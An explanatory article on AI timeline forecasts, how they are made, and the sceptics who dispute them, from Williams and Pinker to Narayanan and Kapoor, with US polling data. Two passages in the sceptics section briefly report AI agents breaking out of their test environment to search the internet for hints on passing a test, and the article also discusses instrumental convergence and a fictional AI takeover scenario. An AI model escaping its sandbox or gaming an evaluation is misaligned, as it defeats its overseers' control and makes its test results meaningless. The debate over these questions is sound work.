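# Public scepticism toward AI forecasts and trend extrapolation, and the demand for empirical evidence

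## What are AI forecasts, and how are they made?

An AI forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do by some future date, how widely people will use it, or what effects that use will have. The most disputed forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. In the field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach AGI or some other stated level of ability. Academics, AI companies, investors, amateur forecasters and a few nonprofits publish timelines, and some also estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Many commentators and much of the public distrust such claims and ask for empirical evidence instead.

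The forecasters became much more alarmed in November 2026. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because its own models were helping. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, responded that the "intelligence explosion" looked set for 2027 after all. He meant a very fast rise in AI ability, which might happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems speed up the research further. Mother Jones collected his statement with others like it in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but added that many of the premises remain contested and that even in this circle most people expect the extreme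 risks in a few years rather than a few months.

### Capability, adoption and effects

"When will AI arrive?" runs several questions together. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and they trace part of the disagreement over dates to people aiming at different targets. (Large language models drafted most of that review, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.)

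A capability forecast concerns what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. An adoption forecast concerns how much people will use AI. Experts on the same institute's panel expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Other forecasts concern the effects of adoption, which forecasters tend to be less sure of. In a World Economic Forum survey reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026), 97% of chief economists expected adoption to rise over the next year, while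 69% expected meaningful productivity gains.

Some people accept bold forecasts of AI's capabilities but reject the bold forecasts of its effects that usually accompany them. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think the explosion in capabilities is already under way and will continue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could push economic growth to 10–15% a year, but Moll and Imas consider anything above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and offer 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

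### What counts as AGI

Sarma and colleagues define AGI much as above, as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is stricter and more precise. It requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

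AI forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues read the later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but a 69-year gap is hard to take as a considered view of how long deployment takes. They also note that framing the question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

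Some forecasters don't define what they are predicting. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that Benaich grades his predictions every year, but nobody can say what he would grade this one against.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

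The simplest method is to survey experts. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers and reported the median answers. These answers are opinions, and they depend on both the respondents' judgment and the survey writers' choice of wording. Building AI systems is also a different skill from predicting when better ones will be built.

Forecasting panels survey the same people repeatedly and include some with a record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 with AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, alongside members of the public and superforecasters, people who have made accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. In the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote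 over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cautions that this skill may not carry over to radically novel events decades away.

Question wording affects panels too. LEAP has asked its members to weigh ready-made scenarios of AI progress. In the discussion under titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, one commenter objects that the baseline scenario already assumed faster progress than the panelists might have suggested on their own, which makes their answers hard to interpret.

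Anyone can contribute to a forecasting platform. Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the website Metaculus, has drawn answers from some 1,800 people, which the site combines into one date. Here too, the forecast depends heavily on the criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces them, and they include a requirement that a single unified system reliably pass a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine.

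Trend extrapolation starts from measurements instead of opinions. The forecaster fits a curve to past results and extends it. A favourite series is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon now is H₀ and it doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d),

and it reaches a target H* after d · log₂(H*/H₀) months. In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success. Suppose that the milestone of interest is a working year, about 2,000 hours. That is a little over nine doublings away. With a doubling time of four months the line gets there in the middle of 2029, and with seven months, in the autumn of 2031.

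Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives some support for both doubling times, reporting that the 50% horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. The forecaster therefore has to choose which period to extrapolate from, and whether to assume the 80% horizon grows at the same rate. They also have to choose a target, but tripling it from one working year to three adds only about six months at the faster rate. A bigger choice is whether to draw the curve as superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

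Models based on computing power also represent the causes of AI progress. They project growth in hardware and investment and improvements in algorithms, and estimate how much computing power a given ability requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's model, which estimates the "effective compute" needed for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

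The amount needed is the weak part of the forecast, since nobody has observed it. The group originally set it using time horizons and now says that this had "huge weaknesses", among them that no one knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. It prefers to use uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. The model assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling. Engineers who work 1.5 times as fast today would work twice as fast after one doubling, three times as fast after two, and five times as fast after three. But this method relies on estimates of uplift, and AI company staff who report on their own speed may overstate how much AI helps them.

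A written scenario tells the future as a story with dates. The best-known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which lists as its inputs trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. The team wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, scrapped the result and did it again, and later added a second, more hopeful branch. Writing a scenario takes judgment at every step, because the writers pick one continuation out of many. The result is concrete enough for a reader to see which events would have to follow which. Readers took the title for a firm date, but the team has since explained that 2027 was its modal year, the single most likely one, and that its members' medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.

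### Probabilities and their checks

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These figures are hard to compare because they can refer to different events and periods. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within a decade, and the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says "maybe 20%" within one year. But Shlegeris's event is much broader, covering anything from death or enslavement to the collateral damage of a war that makes normal life impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the event as a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

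To produce such a number, forecasters usually look for a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate the chance of a new one. Williams notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, and someone who groups AI with them will expect it to take decades too. Someone who uses measured trends in software ability instead will expect a few years. There is no neutral procedure for choosing the class, and much of the disagreement over timelines comes from this choice.

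Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four platforms, with time horizons ranging from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched the observed rates, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. No comparable evidence exists for forecasts of AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main defects, and a forecaster can't build a record on an event that happens at most once.

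### How far apart the forecasts are

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published new dates for two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. The second, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Later that month, Inc. Russia reported, the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The Metaculus date below comes from a copy of the question page saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026. In autumn 2025 the page for Anthony's question still showed June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045.

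| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the panel's definition | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with a quarter of the probability by 2039 and three quarters by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | the same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
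| Metaculus users (Longterm Wiki) | March 2026 | "first general AI system" | September 2032 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Shane Legg (Inc. Russia) | November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 |

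The LEAP medians give the year in which most panelists will agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, and the chance that it happens by 2050, if it happens before 2100, at 50%. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different people's answers, but it means the experts' even-odds date is later than the headline year of 2050.

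Differences in definition seem to explain only a small part of the spread. The Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best experts, while LEAP's AGI need only beat the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder milestone a substantial chance within fourteen months. LEAP's definition also requires commercial availability, a cost limit and the agreement of a majority, which could account for some years of delay but hardly for two decades. This fits Sarma and colleagues' finding that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

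Forecasts also depend on when they are made. The LEAP panelists answered half a year before the METR report, which the AI Futures Project names as the biggest single reason it changed its mind. That group's dates have moved a lot within one year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August he still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%. Not everyone who takes short timelines seriously followed the group in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) keeps the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

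### Measurement, inference and conjecture

Forecasts like these mix measurements, inferences and conjectures, which have very different kinds of support. A measurement is a result obtained from existing systems or people under stated conditions, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for AI systems) or the outcome of a randomised trial. Such a trial assigns people or tasks to AI or no AI by chance, so that the difference in outcomes can be attributed to AI. An inference uses measurements, along with assumptions that others can examine now, to reach a conclusion about something nobody observed directly. A conjecture here means a claim that no present measurement tests.

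The November update contains measurements, inferences, guesses and conjectures within a few lines. The scores of Anthropic's models on well-specified tests are measurements. METR's researchers inferred from these scores that the company's progress runs at about twice its historical rate, though they said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise them. They then guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration comes from AI. Lifland and colleagues used that guess to infer a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Their forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 is a conjecture, however carefully they derived it.

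Conjectures can become testable. In August 2026 even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Nothing could test this forecast until three months later, when METR's estimate counted against it. However, that estimate is itself an inference, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind it. The claim that a superintelligent system would quickly overpower human civilisation has no date by which it can be checked. A reader can weigh the arguments for it, but the test scores published so far neither confirm it nor rule it out.

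## Who distrusts these forecasts, and why?

Some people distrust AI forecasts because they think today's systems don't really work. Others use the systems daily, expect them to get much better, and still think the forecasters are wrong about the speed or the danger. Both groups are called "AI sceptics", which makes the debate hard to follow, because a good answer to one group is often irrelevant to the other.

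Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills*, sorts people by how many of three claims they take seriously: that AI can do what it already does, that it will be able to do a lot more, and that within our natural lifetimes it will do nearly everything better than we can. He thinks most people haven't accepted even the first. He says they have used a chatbot for trivial tasks, remember its failures from years ago and cite studies that were obsolete before publication. He cites no survey to support this. He calls it unreasonable to deny AI's present abilities and wrong to assume that progress stops here, but he allows that someone who expects large gains and doubts superintelligence can be reasonable. The sceptics with the most developed arguments mostly hold a similar position.

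A few people rate AI's capabilities higher than most forecasters do but still reject the danger. Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. But in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he told the writer Yascha Mounk that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" which people absorbed from science fiction, and compared it to the chance that aliens land tomorrow. The comparison is weak because AI, unlike an alien landing, is something people are spending trillions of dollars to bring about. Mounk could also point to a real incident, though one far short of extinction, in which AI agents broke out of their test environment and searched the internet for hints on how to do well in the test.

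### Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence

The philosopher Dan Williams doubts the "superintelligence perspective", the view that recursive self-improvement will start within a few years and quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. In this view, those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps by compressing a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams's own position is "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that capabilities are rising fast, and he doesn't assume that human abilities rest on a mysterious mechanism that no machine could copy.

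His first reason for doubt is about priors, or what we should expect before looking at the specific evidence. The forecasters predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history. Such transformations are rare, so we should need unusually strong evidence to expect one now.

Bayes' rule makes "unusually strong" more exact:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that the evidence is 20 times more probable if the superintelligence perspective is right. Someone who began at 1% should then move to about 17%, and someone who began at 10% should move to about 69%. These two people agree completely about what the evidence shows, and they still end up on opposite sides of the argument.

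Forecasters can reply that extraordinary evidence has started to arrive, and Williams reports much of it himself. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and produced a computer-checked proof that appears to settle one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof, but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published at about the same time, still called it unverified.

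The evidence is impressive, but nearly all of it concerns capability. We would expect brilliant machine mathematics if superintelligence is about to transform the world, but also if AI becomes superb at mathematics while the economy changes slowly. The likelihood ratio for the claim about rapid transformation is therefore much closer to one, and the conclusion still depends mostly on the prior.

Williams is sceptical of the forecasts but knows of no conclusive argument against them. He thinks sceptics therefore have to allow that the forecasters might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He agrees with the forecasters about direction, and thinks the arguments he finds strongest show at most that they are wrong about speed and scale.

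In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, a conversation with Mounk, Williams said he expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in a much shorter time. By any ordinary standard, this is also an extraordinary claim. An appeal to priors would count against his forecast as well as the bolder one, so it can't explain why he accepts one and not the other. He needs more specific reasons to think that progress will slow or hit bottlenecks.

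### Is intelligence one quantity?

Some sceptics doubt that AI ability is a single quantity that a trend line can track. A columnist in ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* objects that "superintelligence" lumps together speed, recall, reasoning and sound judgement in unfamiliar situations, which are different capacities. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made the best-known version of this objection. In autumn 2026 he argued about it in public with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

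The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a 2022 email exchange about GPT-3, an early language model, in which Steven Pinker and the AI critic Gary Marcus were more impressed by its blunders, while Aaronson and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, including one in which an AI that makes paperclips consumes our bodies as raw material.

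Pinker's first argument, as Alexander quotes it in his reply, is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, whereas the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extend from animals to dull humans, to clever humans, to AI and finally to an omniscient superintelligence. He adds that an intelligent system, whatever its design, can only learn about the world through observation and experiment.

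Alexander replies that his argument requires much less than omniscience. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point this intelligence will exceed ours. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason why it should do so just below human level. He adds that Pinker has been doubting the next advance since 2019. Earlier models failed at problems like adding one trophy to two trophies, and Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger ones would keep failing, but GPT-4 answered correctly.

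Alexander also defends treating intelligence as a single scale. Psychologists find that people who do well at one kind of intellectual task tend to do well at others, and they call the common factor g. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. Alexander cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explained about 80% of the variance in AI systems' benchmark scores. He grants that AI is "spiky", much better at some things than at others, but argues that if every skill keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually pass human level.

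Alexander illustrates what he thinks is wrong with Pinker's argument using a joke paper from 2017, *On The Impossibility Of Super-Sized Machines*. It "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human, because size isn't one quantity: some people are tall and thin, others short and fat, and a snake can be many feet long but only a few inches high. But a word like "larger" can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones, such as a cruise ship compared with a person.

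This seems to me—and presumably to most people who have watched the models improve—a

 fair answer to the charge that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning. The evidence for a common factor is weaker support for extending a line. Developers give each generation of models more computing power and data, so nearly all the scores rise together, and a common factor will show up in the statistics whether or not one underlying ability produces it. The scores also cover only what somebody has found a way to grade. The writer of an October 2026 essay in Prospect makes this complaint about AGI, which in practice leaves out empathy and emotional intelligence and keeps whatever is measurable and commercially useful.

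Pinker's point about observation and experiment holds up better. Alexander's most striking example of progress, an OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, comes from mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory. Curing a disease or building a weapon requires waiting for cells to grow and parts to arrive, however clever the AI is. This is a reason to expect slower and more uneven effects, but not to think that AI will stay below human ability.

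Pinker also argues that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (roughly, "Harvard psychologist: playing up 'AI doomsday' doesn't help with the risks"). The standard reply is that the desire isn't necessary, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. A capable system may therefore seek both even if its goal is mundane, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. The agents that broke out of their test environment are a small example, since on Mounk's account they were only after a better result. But it's a big step from there to a system that could defeat everyone who tried to stop it, and instrumental convergence doesn't show that AI could take that step.

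*Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces an older complaint of Pinker's that the worriers start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious assumption after another. The probability of a long chain does fall quickly. If five steps are each 70% likely, given the ones before, the chance that all five hold is about 17%. However, that is close to the lower of Alexander's own estimates, so the chain's length alone doesn't make its conclusion preposterous. To show that the conclusion is preposterous, Pinker has to show that at least one of the steps is very unlikely.

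Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returned to the argument on 23 November. He opens with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then decides that humans are in the way and kills them with biological weapons. He sets beside it Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which range from one in five to one in three, and the fact that 2027 was only weeks away. A reader could easily conclude that Alexander expects to die next year. But in the passage that Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, and 2027 was never a date for extinction. The strangeness of the story is also poor evidence against the general worry, because any story with that much detail is unlikely to come true as written. (The same goes for anyone who finds the worry more convincing because the story is so vivid.)

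Four days later Pinker appeared on a podcast. The episode notes, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), list the questions at issue: whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the odds of extinction come from. The exchange hasn't settled much, but it has narrowed the disagreement. IT之家 reports that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, and that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Their main practical difference is whether to slow down, which depends much more on how likely catastrophe is than on whether intelligence is one quantity.

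### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will keep rising but doubt that the world will change at the same pace. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, which they find in both utopian and dystopian visions.

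The sceptics' main reason is that a better model must get past many bottlenecks before it changes the economy. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that so many things have to go right before AI is useful in practice that its effects, good and bad, will take decades. In support, Mounk recalled that in 2017 someone now very famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and told him that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

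Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology doesn't depend on AI models being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood that view. They also explained why they see little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project, which published that scenario, agrees that the gap is wide. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, beginning with slow adoption. The group takes that thesis to assume that people will be too worried about safety to use AI for a long time, maybe decades. If caution is what slows adoption, Pinker's admission is relevant, because companies have been less cautious than even he, a well-known optimist, expected.

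Bottlenecks in the wider economy matter less for the most dramatic forecasts. If an AI can automate AI research, only the company that built it has to use it for that research to speed up. Hospitals and law firms can take decades to adopt it without slowing that company down. People can also be harmed by an AI system they never adopted, for example in a cyberattack.

Narayanan later allowed for this possibility in a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. This is a large exception, because the AI Futures Project predicts recursive self-improvement. He thinks that even then no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. *At a glance*, the list of essays on Narayanan and Kapoor's site,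 includes one from August 2026 that concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The two findings are compatible, since a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to run a project alone. But if the acceleration continues, Narayanan and Kapoor will have to say whether a gradual speed-up counts as the discontinuity they exempted. I suspect much of the remaining disagreement is about this question.

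### Do the forecasts serve the companies?

Other critics argue that AI companies benefit from such forecasts. The Prospect essayist begins with Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the essayist's view, the press hardly asked where such claims come from. The essayist argues that AI companies have spent years cultivating a myth of geniuses whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and that warning that the product may be too powerful adds to this myth. The linguist Emily Bender complains in the same essay that industry insiders are readily believed whether they promise wonders or disasters, while outside critics are put in a "sceptics box".

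O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees a similar pattern, in which tech leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep us safe from it. The ITWeb columnist adds that once people think of AI as unstoppable, questions about evidence and cost sound like resistance to progress.

The crudest form of this argument is that the companies are just trying to scare us. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes many left-leaning critics making it too readily after Coxon resigned. It fits the facts badly. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested, so he would have lost money by resigning to promote the company. Employees of the AI labs have also published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert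 Wright*, lists beside an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for a slowdown. Amodei's essay is weaker evidence than the letter, because a slowdown that binds everyone could protect a company that is already ahead. Employees have less to gain from that, although those who own shares have some interest in how powerful the technology looks.

Warnings from outside the companies are even harder to explain as marketing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Common Dreams reports that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI existed. The ITWeb columnist compares AI companies with tobacco and fossil-fuel firms, but those firms played down the harm their products did. If the comparison holds, we should worry more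 about what AI companies leave out of their warnings than about the warnings themselves.

Critics can reply that the companies sincerely believe a story that also suits them, which is quite plausible. That is a reason to check their claims carefully against the evidence, but a profitable claim can still be true. The Talking Points Memo writer and Marcus share a better objection, that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. This bears on whether the insiders are right, whatever their motives. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but finds Coxon's account of the thinking inside two leading labs plausible and disconcerting.

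Jack Stilgoe, the Prospect essayist, who studies science policy at University College London, also fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" will draw attention away from the companies' present power. But this assumes that the danger is a fantasy, which is the point in dispute. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, made the same reply to Pinker, arguing that whether AI risk deserves resources depends on whether the risk is serious. Some measures, such as independent oversight of AI companies, would also be useful both to people who fear extinction and to people who fear monopoly.

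### Charts and old fears

Ben Recht's *The Doom Franchise* (2026), written for his graduate seminar on forecasting, places the forecasters in a long line of people who expected the end of the world. He argues that computers have given this old anxiety a new "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". His main precedent is *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model to support the fears of overpopulation that Paul Ehrlich had popularised.

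Recht cites two scholars of science and politics to explain why this matters. Sheila Jasanoff calls such quantified forecasts "technologies of hubris" because they turn a choice about values into a technical question that only certain experts may discuss. Daniel Sarewitz argues that science is bad at settling political disputes because two motivated scientists can always ask for another experiment, so the dispute continues until people with power ignore it and decide for themselves.

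The historical comparison is weaker than it looks. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) also describes a long series of predicted technological disasters, but finds that the older Christian movements differed in kind because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia. The essay adds that one should judge each prediction's reasoning separately. For example, Recht's own list includes climate change, where he is more sympathetic to the activists and describes models consistent with centuries of evidence. So exponential curves, alarming simulations and urgent language appear in both good and bad forecasts. Past failures should still make us more cautious, although they are least informative about extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of it.

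A chart can also make a forecast easier to attack. Someone who states a doubling time tells critics what to measure, unlike someone who only feels that the end is near. Jasanoff's complaint is about who gets to decide, so this doesn't answer it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of AI progress would leave open whether the public wants that progress.

Recht's last argument is that engineers with enough money can shape the world to fit their plans. He therefore regards scenarios like *AI 2027* as "design documents, not forecasts", drawn from what engineers and executives say they want to build. If he's right, accurate predictions are weak evidence of the forecasters' insight. But his argument gives us more reason to expect the predicted capabilities, because companies with trillions of dollars are trying to produce them. This reasoning doesn't extend to the deaths in these scenarios. Recht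 says the technologists want a machine god that will either kill us or keep us as pets, but he offers no evidence that any company is working towards that.

### Political dismissal

Politicians can disregard the forecasts without doubting them. Axios reported in September 2026, in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, that President Trump had rejected guardrails for AI. In rejecting that policy, he gave no reason to think the forecasters had misread a trend. By the end of the month he was meeting the heads of the AI labs, whose companies promised at the White House to police themselves.

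People who accept the boldest forecasts can still oppose regulation. Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* describes a Washington debate between people who want to slow AI down before it kills us and people who want to reach the singularity as soon as possible. Both camps expect something godlike. The writer finds neither future convincing, but leans towards the first camp because AI needs a serious conversation about regulation.

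The best reply to a political dismissal is therefore to ask which claim the politician rejects. If they reject the forecast, they need an argument like Williams's or Narayanan's. If they reject the policy, they may have reasons, such as competition with China, but those reasons aren't evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. Political support isn't evidence for a forecast either. Common Dreams quotes Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for action based on warnings from Hinton and from Meta's AI chief. Their agreement makes the warnings more influential but no more likely to be true.

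## How does the wider public receive the forecasts?

The public is, on the whole, worried about AI. In recent US polls, majorities say that AI is developing too fast and that it might threaten human survival. Majorities also distrust the people who run AI companies, though very few respondents name AI as the issue that matters most to them. Sceptics such as Pinker and Narayanan know the forecasts well and dispute the reasoning, but most people have probably never read a forecast. Pollsters rarely ask whether the public believes a particular forecast, so one has to infer its view from questions about worry, speed and trust.

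### When do people expect powerful AI?

Pollsters seldom ask the public when AI will reach a particular milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute does, and its median public respondent expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2037, seven years later than the median expert. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to AI, asked Americans in 2023 when AI would become sentient, and the median answer was five years. These answers put sentient AI about nine years before AI that can reliably do a day's programming. The samples and survey years differ, but people probably don't have a settled timeline in mind when they answer.

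Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. One of the few exceptions it lists is a YouGov tracker of whether people think robots will ever surpass human intelligence, but it doesn't cover when they expect that to happen.

Questions about the speed of AI development are more common. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, presents a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of US adults said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

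That question is about whether people like the pace of AI development, so it doesn't show what they expect. Someone can find the pace too fast whether they think AGI will arrive in 2030 or in 2080. A March survey by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) came closer to measuring expectations. A slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, though those earlier expectations may have been vague.

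Americans have become more concerned about AI even as more of them use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults in which 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. Pew has also asked since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

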